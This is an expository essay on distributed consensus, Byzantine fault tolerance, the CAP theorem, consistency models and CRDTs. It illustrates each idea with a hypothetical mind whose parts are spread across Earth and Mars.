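| A new leader's first decision | prepare, promise, request to accept, acceptance | 4 | 400 ms |
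| An established leader's own proposal | request to accept, acceptance | 2 | 200 ms |
| A proposal from another site | proposal to leader, request to accept, acceptance | 3 | 300 ms |

An established leader can skip the first two messages because it can collect promises for all future decisions at once. Raft also needs only one round trip to a majority in normal operation. With five sites, the leader needs only the two fastest replies, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest sites.

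A variant called Fast Paxos saves a delay by letting any node send its proposal straight to all the others, but this can require more nodes. Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra (2025), in *Revisiting Lower Bounds for Two-Step Consensus*, restate Lamport's limit: a protocol that survives f crashes, and can still decide in two delays after e crashes, needs at least 2e + f + 1 or 2f + 1 nodes, whichever is larger. By this rule, five nodes can survive two crashes but can still decide in two delays after only one. Deciding that quickly after two crashes takes seven nodes. Ryabinin and colleagues re-examined the limit because newer protocols, such as Egalitarian Paxos, decide in two delays with fewer nodes.

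Agreement takes longer when proposals conflict. In *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (2004), Lamport proved that, except in two cases, no completely general protocol can be faster than Paxos when requests conflict.

A mind that takes 200 milliseconds to reach each decision can still make more than five a second, because a leader can propose its 142nd decision before it receives confirmation of the 141st. But if each decision depends on the result of the one before, the mind can make at most five a second.

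### What this means for a spread-out mind

A mind that uses Paxos or Raft may stall, but its parts never reach conflicting decisions, however late their messages arrive. This guarantee assumes that the parts follow the protocol. Tolerating parts that send false messages (Byzantine faults) requires a stronger protocol. The designer can't also guarantee that the mind will always decide in time, but long stalls should be rare in a network that usually delivers messages promptly.

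The mind also needs a majority of its parts to be running and able to reach each other. It needs this majority because its parts can't tell whether a silent node has failed or is just slow. If they can tell, the requirement can disappear. In a fully synchronous system, silence past a known deadline proves that a node has failed, and Dwork and colleagues note that consensus can then survive any number of crashes. Chandra and Toueg found that some of the more accurate failure detectors also make a majority unnecessary.

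If the mind relies on majorities, its speed depends on where those majorities are. Suppose three of its five sites are on Earth and two are on Mars. The Earth sites can make a decision in about 200 milliseconds without waiting for Mars, and the result reaches Mars 3 to 22 minutes later. If one Earth site crashes, the mind can still decide, but the other two Earth sites need a reply from Mars, so each decision takes 6 to 44 minutes.

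## Reasoning with faulty or compromised parts

Paxos and Raft need every part to report its own records truthfully. In the Paxos example, a single false report could have given the mind two conflicting decisions. If São Paulo had told Nairobi that it had never accepted Jupiter, Nairobi could have got Saturn chosen, even though Tokyo and London might already have acted on Jupiter.

Byzantine faults like this needn't be deliberate. For example, a faulty sensor may output a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one processor reads it as 0 and another as 1.

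### Three parts can't survive one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many parts a system needs to survive such faults. They retold the problem two years later as a story about an army besieging a city, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

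- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

The traitors are the only difficulty because, unlike in the two generals puzzle, every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone can tell when a message is missing.

Before Pease and colleagues published their proof, people generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. To see why they can't, suppose Tokyo gives the orders and London receives "Jupiter" from Tokyo. São Paulo then tells London that its own order from Tokyo was "Saturn". There are two possible explanations:

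- Tokyo is honest and sent "Jupiter" to both sites, but São Paulo is lying. London must obey Tokyo and choose Jupiter.
- Tokyo is faulty and sent different orders, which São Paulo reported truthfully. London must make the same choice as São Paulo.

London receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose Jupiter in both. By the same reasoning, São Paulo must obey the order it received directly, which is Saturn in the second case. The two honest sites then point the telescope in different directions.

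Pease and colleagues proved that three nodes can't solve the problem even with infinitely many rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement is no easier: if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, they still need just as many loyal generals as they would for exact agreement.

A fourth site solves the problem. Tokyo sends its order to London, São Paulo and Nairobi, which then tell one another what they received. Each site takes the majority of its three reports, or a default such as "don't move" if there is no majority. This lets the honest sites agree without working out which site lied. If Nairobi is lying, London and São Paulo each have two truthful reports. If Tokyo is lying, the other three are honest and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

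In general, a system needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine faults. If six nodes could tolerate two faults, then three computers running two nodes each could tolerate one faulty computer, because it would account for only two faulty nodes. But three computers cannot tolerate a Byzantine fault.

### The price of tolerating liars

Agreement also takes time. A deterministic protocol that tolerates f faulty parts needs f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, the same number as when faulty parts can only crash. If a mind has parts on Earth and Mars and each round takes 22 minutes, tolerating three faulty parts can take 88 minutes.

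Random choices can reduce the number of rounds needed to reach agreement when many parts may be faulty. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* describes a protocol that takes 10 rounds on average, as long as fewer than half the nodes are faulty and the faulty ones are fixed in advance. A deterministic protocol that tolerates 100 faults can take 101 rounds. The randomized protocol relies on digital signatures and a known limit on message delay.

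The network also needs enough separate routes, because a faulty node can change messages that pass through it. To tolerate f faulty nodes, the network must stay connected when any 2f nodes are removed. Any two nodes without a direct link then have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no intermediate node, so most of the routes contain no faulty node. A ring has only two routes between any pair of nodes, so it can't guarantee agreement with even one faulty node, however many nodes it has.

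The number of messages also grows quickly. In Lamport and colleagues' original procedure, nodes report what others reported about what others reported, and so on. With 31 nodes and ten possible traitors, this takes over two quadrillion separate reports, although nodes can bundle many of them together.

Later protocols need far fewer messages, but Dolev and Reischuk (1982) found a minimum for deterministic ones in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*. Suppose a protocol must tolerate 100 faults, and London normally receives messages from only 50 nodes. If those 50 are all faulty, they can behave normally towards everyone else and send London nothing. London has to decide without any information, and may contradict the others. Dolev and Reischuk used this argument to prove that, in some runs, working nodes must send at least 51 messages to each of 51 nodes, or 2,601 in total.

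The minimum number of messages needed to reach a decision grows with the square of the number of faults. A mind with a million nodes that must tolerate 300,000 faulty ones needs at least about 22.5 billion messages for one decision, an average of 22,500 per node. *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, notes that the same argument works even if faulty nodes only lose messages and never send false ones.

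Randomness can also get around this minimum. The blockchain Algorand, for instance, saves messages by picking small random committees to make decisions. But its designers have to assume that an attacker who takes over a node can't stop messages the node has already sent.

### What signatures change

A digital signature is data attached to a message that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. Faulty nodes can still lie about their own observations, send conflicting messages and refuse to pass messages on. But if they alter an honest node's message or invent one, other nodes can detect the forgery.

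Signed orders solve the problem for the three sites. If Tokyo signs "Jupiter" for London and "Saturn" for São Paulo, the two sites can show each other their orders. Both then have proof that Tokyo is faulty, and both can follow the same default. If message delay has a known limit, signed orders let the honest sites agree no matter how many others are faulty.

The order may still reach some sites too late. Suppose two of the four sites, Tokyo and Nairobi, are faulty. Nairobi could hold back a signed order for Saturn until the last round and then send it only to London, which would have no time to tell São Paulo. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong prevented this by requiring one more signature each round. As Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, an order arriving in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one honest node has signed it. Here the third round is the last, so the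 order needs three signatures. Only two sites are faulty, so London or São Paulo must have signed it and sent it to the other.

Signatures help less when every node has its own proposal. If the mind must choose Jupiter whenever all the honest nodes propose it, the honest nodes have to outnumber the faulty ones, because a faulty node can sign its own false proposal. A system with f faulty nodes then needs at least 2f + 1 nodes in total.

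If the network is only partially synchronous, the requirement goes back up to 3f + 1, and Dwork and colleagues proved that signatures don't reduce it. Suppose Tokyo is faulty again, and the link between London and São Paulo is slow. Tokyo agrees on Jupiter with London and on Saturn with São Paulo. Each honest site must eventually decide without hearing from the other, because the other might be the faulty one. When the link recovers, the signatures prove that Tokyo sent contradictory messages, but London and São Paulo have already made different decisions.

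Signatures don't reduce the f + 1 rounds either, but they do save messages in large systems. With 301 nodes and up to 100 faults, Dolev and Reischuk's minimum is 2,601 messages with signatures and about 7,600 without them.

### How a practical protocol works

In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov introduced Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a protocol for keeping copies of a system identical on a network with unpredictable delays. It uses larger quorums than Paxos. With four sites and one possible fault, a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least two sites, so at least one of the shared sites is working correctly.

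Suppose Tokyo is the leader and someone asks the mind to point its telescope at Jupiter.

1. Tokyo gives the request a number, say 142, and sends it to London, São Paulo and Nairobi.
2. Each of them tells all the other sites that it has received Jupiter as request 142. An honest site backs only one request for each number under the same leader.
3. When a site knows that three sites, including itself and Tokyo, back Jupiter, it is "prepared" and tells all the others. No other request can get three backers under Tokyo, because at least one honest site would have to back both.
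4. When a site knows that three sites are prepared, it carries out the request and replies. Whoever made the request waits for two matching replies, since at least one of them must come from an honest site.

If Tokyo, the leader, stalls or sends conflicting requests, the other sites time out and move on to the next leader. The new leader collects reports from three sites on what they had prepared. If any honest site has already carried out Jupiter, at least three sites claimed to have prepared it, so at least one honest site among those reporting to the new leader has proof that it was prepared. The new leader must then keep Jupiter as request 142. Like Paxos, PBFT may stall while messages are badly delayed, but it doesn't let honest sites reach conflicting decisions.

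In steps 2 and 3, every site sends messages to every other site. With 100 sites, one decision takes about 20,000 messages. HotStuff, which Maofan Yin, Dahlia Malkhi and colleagues published in 2019, reduces this to about 700. The sites send their votes only to the leader, which combines them into one short certificate and sends it to all the others.

But each HotStuff decision passes through the leader several times. If each message takes 100 milliseconds, the basic version needs about 700 milliseconds to confirm a decision, compared with 300 for PBFT. As with Paxos, overlapping successive decisions helps only if they don't depend on one another. A mind with distant parts may therefore prefer to send more messages and decide sooner.

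The saving also assumes a working leader. If many leaders in a row are faulty, the total can again grow with the square of the number of nodes. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)* that a partially synchronous protocol can keep its worst case to that rate of growth.

### When the parts fail together

All these guarantees assume that at most f nodes are faulty. The table shows how likely a system is to exceed that limit if each node has a 10% chance of being faulty.

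| Parts | Faults tolerated | Chance of too many, if faults are independent | Chance of too many, if all parts share one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 33 | Less than one in a billion | 10% |

Extra parts greatly reduce the chance of failure when faults are independent, but they don't help when every part has the same fault. Most real systems are somewhere in between, and even a rare shared fault limits how much extra parts can help. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw disables every part at once, the chance of failure can't fall below 1%, however many parts the mind has.

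Identical copies are especially risky, because an attacker who finds a way into one can use it on all of them. One remedy is to have a different team write the software for each part, but the teams' mistakes may still coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. They ran every program on a million test cases. More than one program failed in 1,255 of these cases, far more than if the failures had been independent, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

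Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A mind that checks one model's reasoning with another may therefore get much less protection than the number of models suggests.

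Using different programs also makes voting harder. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on all the working processors producing the same output from the same input. Identical copies do this easily, but two different programs may give different answers that are both reasonable, so the designer has to decide which differences count as faults.

### Agreement isn't truth

A Byzantine protocol can give every honest part the same information without making that information correct. If the mind's only camera is in Tokyo and reports Saturn as Jupiter, the protocol will spread the mistake to every site. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate input devices for important data. The processors still need to agree on what each device reported, because a faulty device may send different values to different processors.

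More devices improve accuracy only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose each camera is wrong 10% of the time and the mind accepts the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three cameras and 0.03% of the time with eleven. If all the cameras have the same defect and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many cameras there are.

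The same problem arises when a mind learns in many places at once. Each node computes a change to the shared model, and the system averages these changes. A single faulty node can shift an ordinary average by any amount. If four nodes propose changing a number by 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a faulty fifth proposes 1,000, the average is about 202.

One remedy is to discard the f highest and f lowest values before averaging. With one possible fault, this leaves 3, 3 and 4, whose average is about 3.3. If no more than f nodes are faulty, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest nodes' values. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used a filter of this kind to help language-model agents agree on a number, but they note that an attacker could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. In learning, a series of such proposals could gradually push the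 model in the wrong direction. The filter can also discard honest updates. If only one site has seen a rare event, its update may look faulty, and the mind will fail to learn from the event.

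## What a mind must give up when its parts lose contact

The network connecting a mind's parts can fail even if every part is honest and working. In a partition, the network splits into groups of nodes that cannot reach each other. Under Paxos, a group that still contains a majority of the nodes can carry on, while everyone else waits. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no system can keep every group working during a partition and also guarantee that none of them gives an outdated answer. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proved it.

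Their result is known as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. It concerns the simplest kind of shared data, a single value that any node can read or change (write). The three terms have precise meanings:

- **Consistency** is the atomicity described earlier, also known as linearizability. Once a write has finished, every read that starts afterwards returns the new value or a later one.
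- **Availability** means that every request to a working node eventually gets an answer. An error message doesn't count, but there is no deadline.
- **Partition tolerance** means that the system keeps both of these promises even if the network loses any number of messages.

To see why no system can have all three, suppose Tokyo and London each hold a copy of the mind's plan, which is to point the telescope at Jupiter. The network then loses every message between them.

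1. Someone in Tokyo changes the target to Saturn. Availability requires Tokyo to complete the change, although it can't reach London.
2. Later, someone asks London for the target. London must answer too.
3. London has received exactly what it would have received if nobody had changed the plan. In that case the only correct answer would be Jupiter, so London answers Jupiter.

The read started after the write had finished, so a consistent system had to return Saturn. The same argument works with any number of nodes on each side of the break.

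Gilbert and Lynch proved that the limit holds even if every node has a timer and every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. London can then work out that the network is losing messages, but it doesn't learn the new target.

Timers help while the network is working. Without them, a late message looks the same as a lost one, so a system that always answers will sometimes give outdated answers even in runs where every message arrives. With timers, each site can ask a central node for the current value and wait for the longest possible round trip. If no reply comes, the site answers with the latest value it has. Its answers can then be outdated only if the network has lost messages. In Gilbert and Lynch's version of this scheme, the outdated answers also stop within a fixed time after the network recovers.

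### Why "pick two" is misleading

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) points out that partition tolerance is an assumption about the network. Designers cannot choose whether a cable breaks, so the theorem's frequent summary, "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", wrongly suggests that they could give up partition tolerance and keep the other two. If a designer assumes that partitions never happen and one does, the program may do anything, including deleting data.

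A system must choose between consistency and availability only while a partition lasts. It can also choose differently for different data, or for different operations on the same data. Twelve years after the conjecture, according to *NoSQL Databases* (2020), Brewer wrote that all three properties are "more continuous than binary". Kleppmann objects that this is a rule of thumb and not the theorem, in which each property either holds in every run or doesn't. But it's useful advice, because the theorem only rules out combining perfect consistency with perfect availability, and many designers can accept slightly less of one.

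The theorem's definition of availability is stricter than the everyday one. If London loses contact with four other sites, those four can use Paxos to keep working, and anyone who can reach them gets an answer. The system still doesn't count as available, because London is running but can't answer. Kleppmann notes that many systems with very high uptime fail the definition for similar reasons.

The definition of availability is also weaker than the everyday one, because it sets no deadline. If every partition eventually ends, London can wait two weeks, give the right answer and still count as available. Kleppmann concludes that the theorem holds only if a partition might last forever. But the two copies can never come to match during an endless partition, so the original theorem doesn't show that looser consistency is easier to achieve. He proposes measuring availability by the share of requests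 answered within a deadline, such as 500 milliseconds, and treating a partition as a very long delay. A mind that has to act within 500 milliseconds must then choose between consistency and availability whenever a partition lasts longer than that, even if it is sure to end.

### Delay forces the same choice

A node can't observe a partition directly. London sends a message, waits, and eventually must either abandon the operation or go ahead with the information it has. Sending the message again only postpones the decision. If London times out after 50 milliseconds and a reply takes 200, it faces this choice every time, even though the network is working.

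The computer scientist Daniel Abadi extended CAP to PACELC, under which a system must choose between availability and consistency (A or C) during a partition (P), and between latency and consistency (L or C) otherwise (E, for "else"). A system can favor consistency in one case but not the other. When the network was working, Yahoo's PNUTS database saved time by letting users read a nearby copy that might be out of date. But if a partition cut off the main copy of a record, PNUTS blocked changes to that record to avoid creating conflicting versions. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) combines both choices in one numerical relationship between inconsistency, unavailability and latency, with CAP as a special case.

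Theorists had already found a minimum for the delay, which Kleppmann credits to Richard Lipton and Jonathan Sandberg (not the Sandberg who designed Zeus). The time for a read plus the time for a write must be at least the one-way network delay. This is true even for sequential consistency, a weaker guarantee than linearizability. Sequential consistency requires all operations to fit into one order that matches the order at each site, but not necessarily real time across sites.

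Suppose Tokyo and London share a telescope, and each has a flag in shared memory. To claim the telescope, a site raises its own flag and then checks that the other's is down. Messages take 100 milliseconds, and both sites start at the same moment. If each site finishes both steps in less than 100 milliseconds, neither hears from the other in time, so each finds the other's flag down and takes the telescope. No single order of events is consistent with this result, because the later check would come after both flags went up and would therefore find the other site's flag raised.

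The designer can choose whether reads or writes have to wait. Attiya and Welch showed in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* that if clocks agree perfectly, either can be instant while the other takes one network delay, even with full linearizability. For example, Tokyo could send London a new plan, and both could adopt it exactly 100 milliseconds later. Each site could then read its own copy without waiting. Alternatively, writes could finish immediately, and each read could wait 100 milliseconds for any earlier changes to arrive.

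If the clocks don't agree perfectly, linearizability makes reads and writes slower, by an amount that depends on how much message delays vary. Attiya and Welch proved that if the longest and shortest delays differ by u, a write takes at least u/2 in the worst case and a read at least u/4. Later work raised the minimum for reads to u/2. If messages between Tokyo and London take anywhere from 100 to 500 milliseconds, the slowest reads and writes therefore each take at least 200 milliseconds. Under sequential consistency, either reads or writes can still be instant, though in Attiya and Welch's method the other can take a full second.

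A mind that needs both reads and writes to be instant has to accept a weaker guarantee of consistency. *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988) proposed a shared memory that can become inconsistent but is simpler, faster and cheaper than the alternatives. According to Kleppmann, causal consistency is the strongest guarantee that never makes a read or write wait for the network. It only requires causes to appear before their effects at every site.

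### A mind on Earth and Mars

Suppose half of a mind is on Earth and the other half is on Mars. Messages take 3 to 22 minutes each way. About every 26 months, at solar conjunction, the sun comes between the planets and blocks contact for about two weeks. If the mind thinks a million times as fast as a human, it does about 42 years' worth of human thinking during a 22-minute delay, and about 38,000 years' worth during two weeks without contact.

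While the link is working, the mind only has to choose between latency and consistency. The planets' orbits are predictable, so the halves can schedule changes in advance. When the delay is 22 minutes, a change sent from Earth at noon can take effect on both planets at 12:22, and each half can read its own copy instantly. This method fails during conjunction, because the half on Earth would adopt the change but the half on Mars would never receive it.

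The table shows what each half may do alone during those two weeks.

| Decision | If consistency comes first | If availability comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a machine that only one half uses | The half that uses it decides | The half that uses it decides |
| Change the shared long-term plan | At most one half may do this | Both may do this |
| Spend from a shared account of $10 million | At most one half may do this | Both may do this, up to $10 million each |
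| Add to a shared catalogue of asteroids | At most one half may do this | Both may do this |

If consistency comes first and Earth may still change the plan, Mars has to stop doing anything that depends on the current version. But conjunction is predictable, so the halves can agree beforehand to freeze the plan, and both can then keep reading it. Neither can change it until contact returns, even if Earth discovers on the second day that the plan is dangerous.

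If the mind puts availability first, both halves can respond to surprises, but their responses may conflict. The half on Earth could cancel a project while the half on Mars spends the project's whole budget.

Dividing a resource in advance avoids some of these conflicts. If each half may spend $5 million during conjunction, they can't exceed their combined budget, though one may run out while the other has money left. Similarly, a cash machine that loses contact with its bank still pays out, but only up to a limit such as $200, so the bank risks a small loss.

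### Putting the halves back together

When contact returns, the halves have to make their copies the same again and deal with any conflicting actions they took. They start by working out which changes they made independently. They can't do this with Lamport's logical clocks, but they can with a version vector, which counts each half's changes separately. Suppose Earth's copy of the plan includes seven changes by Earth and three by Mars, while Mars's copy includes five by Earth and six by Mars. Each copy has changes that the other lacks, so the halves changed the plan independently. If Mars's copy had included only three changes by Mars instead of six, Earth's copy would have been the newer version.

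Some data is easy to merge. The halves can combine their asteroid catalogues by keeping every entry in either. An entry that Earth deleted may then reappear from Mars's copy, so they also need a list of deletions. Payments are also easy to merge, because their order doesn't affect the final balance. But if Earth spent $7 million and Mars spent $6 million, the account is $3 million short, and the mind has to borrow money or cancel an order.

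There may be no obvious way to combine two versions of a long-term plan. Keeping the most recent one is simple, but it discards the other half's work. The halves can instead discuss the differences and choose a version together, but the planets are near their greatest distance apart at conjunction, so each question and answer takes more than 40 minutes. Each half must then review every decision it based on a rejected version. For a fast mind, that could be equivalent to thousands of years of work.

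Merging the records doesn't undo actions in the outside world. If the half on Mars launched a probe under its own plan, adopting Earth's plan won't bring the probe back. The mind can only compensate, perhaps by giving the probe a new task. A half that expects contact to return can avoid some of these problems by recording what it wants to do and postponing anything irreversible.

The blogger scijones speculated in *thinking about parallel computing for thinking* that a hive mind could splinter and still act quickly, as long as a later repair process got every part to agree on one sequence of events. This works only if the parts still want to reconcile and accept the same way of doing it. Parts that can rewrite their goals while separated may no longer want to reconcile or agree on how to do it. A mind that puts availability first for most things therefore has a good reason to freeze its goals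 and its rules for merging until contact returns.

While two parts can't exchange messages, no design lets them both accept changes to the same data and always give up-to-date answers. But the network determines how often they lose contact. A relay spacecraft on Earth's orbit around the sun, a sixth of the way around from Earth, could pass messages around the sun during conjunction. A message would take about 28 minutes instead of 22, but the two-week break would happen only if the relay failed. Extra relays would make breaks even rarer. When the planets are 22 light-minutes apart, though, a consistent read and a consistent write together take at least 22 minutes on any network.

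## Consistency models as degrees of unity

A mind that can't wait for the latest information can still have some guarantee about the information it uses. A consistency model defines which values a read may return when several copies of the data exist. One model is stronger than another if it allows fewer histories, meaning sequences of reads and writes at the various sites. The 2015 survey *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* arranges the known models in a hierarchy by strength.

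Computer scientists designed these models for databases and computer memory. The models can also describe degrees of unity in a mind, if we treat each belief as a stored value that any site can read or change. This interpretation is not part of any theorem, and it fails in some important ways.

### Five models, from strongest to weakest

The strongest of the five is linearizability, the form of consistency in the CAP theorem. Suppose Tokyo finishes changing the belief "the probe is working" to "the probe is damaged". Any site that checks afterwards must find "damaged". A mind with linearizable beliefs would act as if it were all in one place. But Attiya and Welch showed that both recalling and changing a belief would involve waiting, unless the sites' clocks agreed perfectly.

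Under sequential consistency, the single order of events doesn't have to match real time. This allows a history that linearizability forbids:

1. Tokyo finishes changing "working" to "damaged".
2. A second later, London checks and finds "working".

The history is acceptable because London's check could come first in the single order. In a mind like this, every part would go through the same sequence of beliefs, but some would lag behind others. The mind could either recall beliefs instantly or change them instantly, but the other operation would have to wait for the network.

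Causal consistency only requires causes to appear before their effects, so different sites may see unrelated changes in different orders. This allows another kind of history:

1. Tokyo records "the fuel tank is leaking", then looks for engine reports and finds none.
2. London records "the engine is overheating", then looks for fuel reports and finds none.

Sequential consistency forbids this, just as it stops Tokyo and London from each finding the other's telescope flag down. In a causally consistent mind, a part that received a conclusion would always have the reasons for it too. But two parts could act on different pictures of the same situation, each unaware of what the other had just learned. Neither part would have to wait for the network before recalling or changing a belief. Causal consistency requires extra bookkeeping, because each change has to carry a record of the changes it depends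 on, and a site can't use it until those have arrived.

Session guarantees are weaker promises about a series of operations by one user, which in a mind could be one train of thought. There are four common ones:

- Read your writes: it always finds what it has recorded itself.
- Monotonic reads: once it has seen one version of a belief, it never sees an older one.
- Monotonic writes: every site sees its changes in the order it made them.
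- Writes follow reads: anyone who sees a change it made also sees what it had read before making it.

Causal consistency includes all four, but a system can offer only some of them. Without the last one, the following could happen:

1. Tokyo records "the camera is faulty".
2. London reads this and records "ignore last night's picture of a new moon".
3. São Paulo reads London's instruction but finds nothing about the camera.

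Each train of thought would make sense on its own, but parts of the mind could pick up conclusions without the reasons for them.

These guarantees don't require sites to wait for one another as long as each train of thought stays at one site. Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases, points out that a system can't guarantee causal consistency or read-your-writes consistency if it needs total availability, meaning that users can turn to any working node. If a train of thought moved from Tokyo to London just after the link broke, it couldn't read in London what it had just recorded in Tokyo. A totally available system can still provide the other three session guarantees.

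Eventual consistency is the weakest of the five. According to *Consistency in Distributed Data Stores* (2016), it guarantees only that the copies will eventually match. Tokyo could record "damaged", then read "working", then "damaged", then "working" again. A mind like this could forget what it had just learned, remember it and forget it again.

scijones treats eventual consistency as the minimum for a swarm's knowledge to count as belonging to a single mind. This is a very low bar. A common definition promises that the copies will match only if the system stops accepting changes, and a mind that keeps learning never stops.

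### The strongest guarantee without waiting

Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin (2011), in *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence*, worked out how strong a consistency guarantee can be if no site ever has to wait. They studied systems in which reads and writes always finish, whichever messages the network loses, and in which the copies converge, so that a site that can receive another's messages eventually takes in its changes. Some of these systems can guarantee real-time causal consistency, but none can guarantee anything stronger.

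Real-time causal consistency adds one condition to causal consistency: if one operation finished before another started, the system may not treat the later one as having come first. Suppose Tokyo records "working" at noon and London, which hasn't received this, records "damaged" at one o'clock. Under causal consistency, a system that settled all such conflicts in Tokyo's favor could treat "working" as the newer belief, but real-time causal consistency forbids this. In Mahajan and colleagues' version, a site that has received both changes finds both values and can then choose between them or combine them.

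The convergence condition is necessary because a system can achieve very strong consistency by never communicating. If Tokyo and London each used only their own records, their histories would satisfy a rule stricter than causal consistency and neither site would ever wait, but they would be two separate minds.

To prove the limit, suppose a system has a stronger guarantee, one that excludes some history real-time causal consistency allows. An opponent who controls the network can deliver exactly the messages this history needs. Each site must answer requests and apply the changes it receives, and it has no other information, so together the sites produce the excluded history.

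This doesn't rule out guarantees that are neither stronger nor weaker than real-time causal consistency. Mahajan and colleagues left open whether any useful ones exist.

*Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo, 2025) proves a similar boundary for a wide range of data types. Sites can always answer immediately if and only if the rules never require a single order for concurrent operations. Messages between sites can establish which events influenced which, but ordering events that did not influence each other takes extra coordination.

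Some guarantees that look modest therefore cannot be met. Suppose a mind accepts outdated beliefs as long as no read misses more than the nine latest changes in a single shared order. While the link is down, Tokyo changes one belief ten times and London changes another ten times. Each then reads the other's belief and finds the original version. Whichever read comes last in the order has missed ten changes, one more than allowed.

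Whether sites must wait for one another also depends on the kind of operation. Attiya and colleagues describe a form of causal consistency in which sites never have to wait for ordinary reads and writes. They do have to wait when reading a shared counter and adding to it in one step, because otherwise two isolated sites could both take the same number.

Dishonest parts weaken the guarantee further. Suppose Nairobi sends one series of changes to Tokyo and a conflicting series to London. If the honest sites require each site's changes to form a single sequence, Tokyo and London can never merge their records. Mahajan and colleagues instead treat the two series as if they came from two different sites, so Tokyo and London can accept both and continue as one system.

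### Merging evidence without coordination

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) reports that some of the best key-value stores, a simple kind of database, can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. Anna, a key-value store that avoided coordination, ran more than 100 times faster.

The CALM (consistency as logical monotonicity) theorem identifies the tasks for which this is possible. A program is monotonic if extra input can add to its output but never remove anything from it. According to the theorem, a program can reach the same result regardless of message order, without coordination, if and only if it is monotonic.

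Suppose Tokyo is waiting for London to release a telescope, London is waiting for São Paulo to release a radio dish, and São Paulo is waiting for Tokyo to release a computer. A site that receives all three facts can immediately report that the sites are stuck, because no further fact about who is waiting for whom can remove the loop. But before London deletes a file that appears unused, it has to check with every other site, because a single link to the file from Nairobi would make the deletion a mistake.

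Hellerstein proposed the theorem as a conjecture in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues proved it. The difficult part was separating coordination from the ordinary exchange of data. They counted messages as coordination if the program needs them no matter how the data is divided, even when one machine has all of it. For example, London may have a record of every link to the file, but it still needs messages from the other sites to confirm that the record is complete. Ameloot and colleagues also showed that monotonic programs are exactly the ones that don't need to know which machines are in the network, so a mind could pool evidence without a list of its own parts.

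Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, put this idea into practice. Their contents change in only one direction, as in a set that can gain members but not lose them. Any two copies can merge automatically and in any order, and repeating a merge has no further effect.

Suppose Tokyo and London are looking for a planet around a distant star, which dims slightly each time the planet passes in front of it. They give every dip in brightness a unique label.

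| Site | Observations |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | dip 1, dip 2 |
| London | dip 1, dip 3 |
| Either site after merging | dip 1, dip 2, dip 3 |

If the rule is to report a possible planet after three dips, neither site can report one alone, but either can once it has merged the two sets. Further observations can only add to the total.

The sites can also send only the changes to their sets, rather than the whole sets each time. The *WP2 report* from SyncFree, a research project on CRDTs, describes this second kind of CRDT. It uses much less bandwidth, but the network has to deliver every change reliably and in causal order.

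### How beliefs differ from stored values

Beliefs come in degrees, and merging them is harder than merging observations. Suppose the odds that the star has a planet start at 1 to 27, and each dip independently triples them. Tokyo and London have two dips each, so both put the odds at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The three dips together give even odds, or 50%. But if the sites combined their conclusions instead of their observations, they would count dip 1 twice and get odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

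Probabilities can also fall as the set of observations grows, for example if the star doesn't dim on a night when the planet should have passed in front of it. Two sites that use the same method will still reach the same probability once they have the same evidence, whatever order it arrived in, but their probabilities may differ until then.

Small differences like this may not matter much. Stochastic gradient descent trains a model through many small corrections, and Hellerstein and Alvaro cite Hogwild!, a way of running it on several processors without coordination. Its designers proved that Hogwild! converges to the best solution in the same cases as a version that keeps the processors in step. A mind with graded beliefs may therefore need less consistency than the models suggest, though Hellerstein and Alvaro left open how this result relates to the CALM theorem.

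According to the blog Aphyr, linearizability is local, meaning that if every item in a system is linearizable on its own, the whole system is too. Sequential consistency lacks this property, so a mind couldn't achieve it by managing each belief separately. In the example of the leaking fuel tank and the overheating engine, each report's history is sequentially consistent on its own, but the two together are not.

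Even linearizability doesn't prevent beliefs from contradicting each other. Every site could have up-to-date copies of both "the probe is in orbit" and "the probe has landed". Consistency models only determine which version of a belief a site reads, so the mind has to detect contradictions by reasoning.

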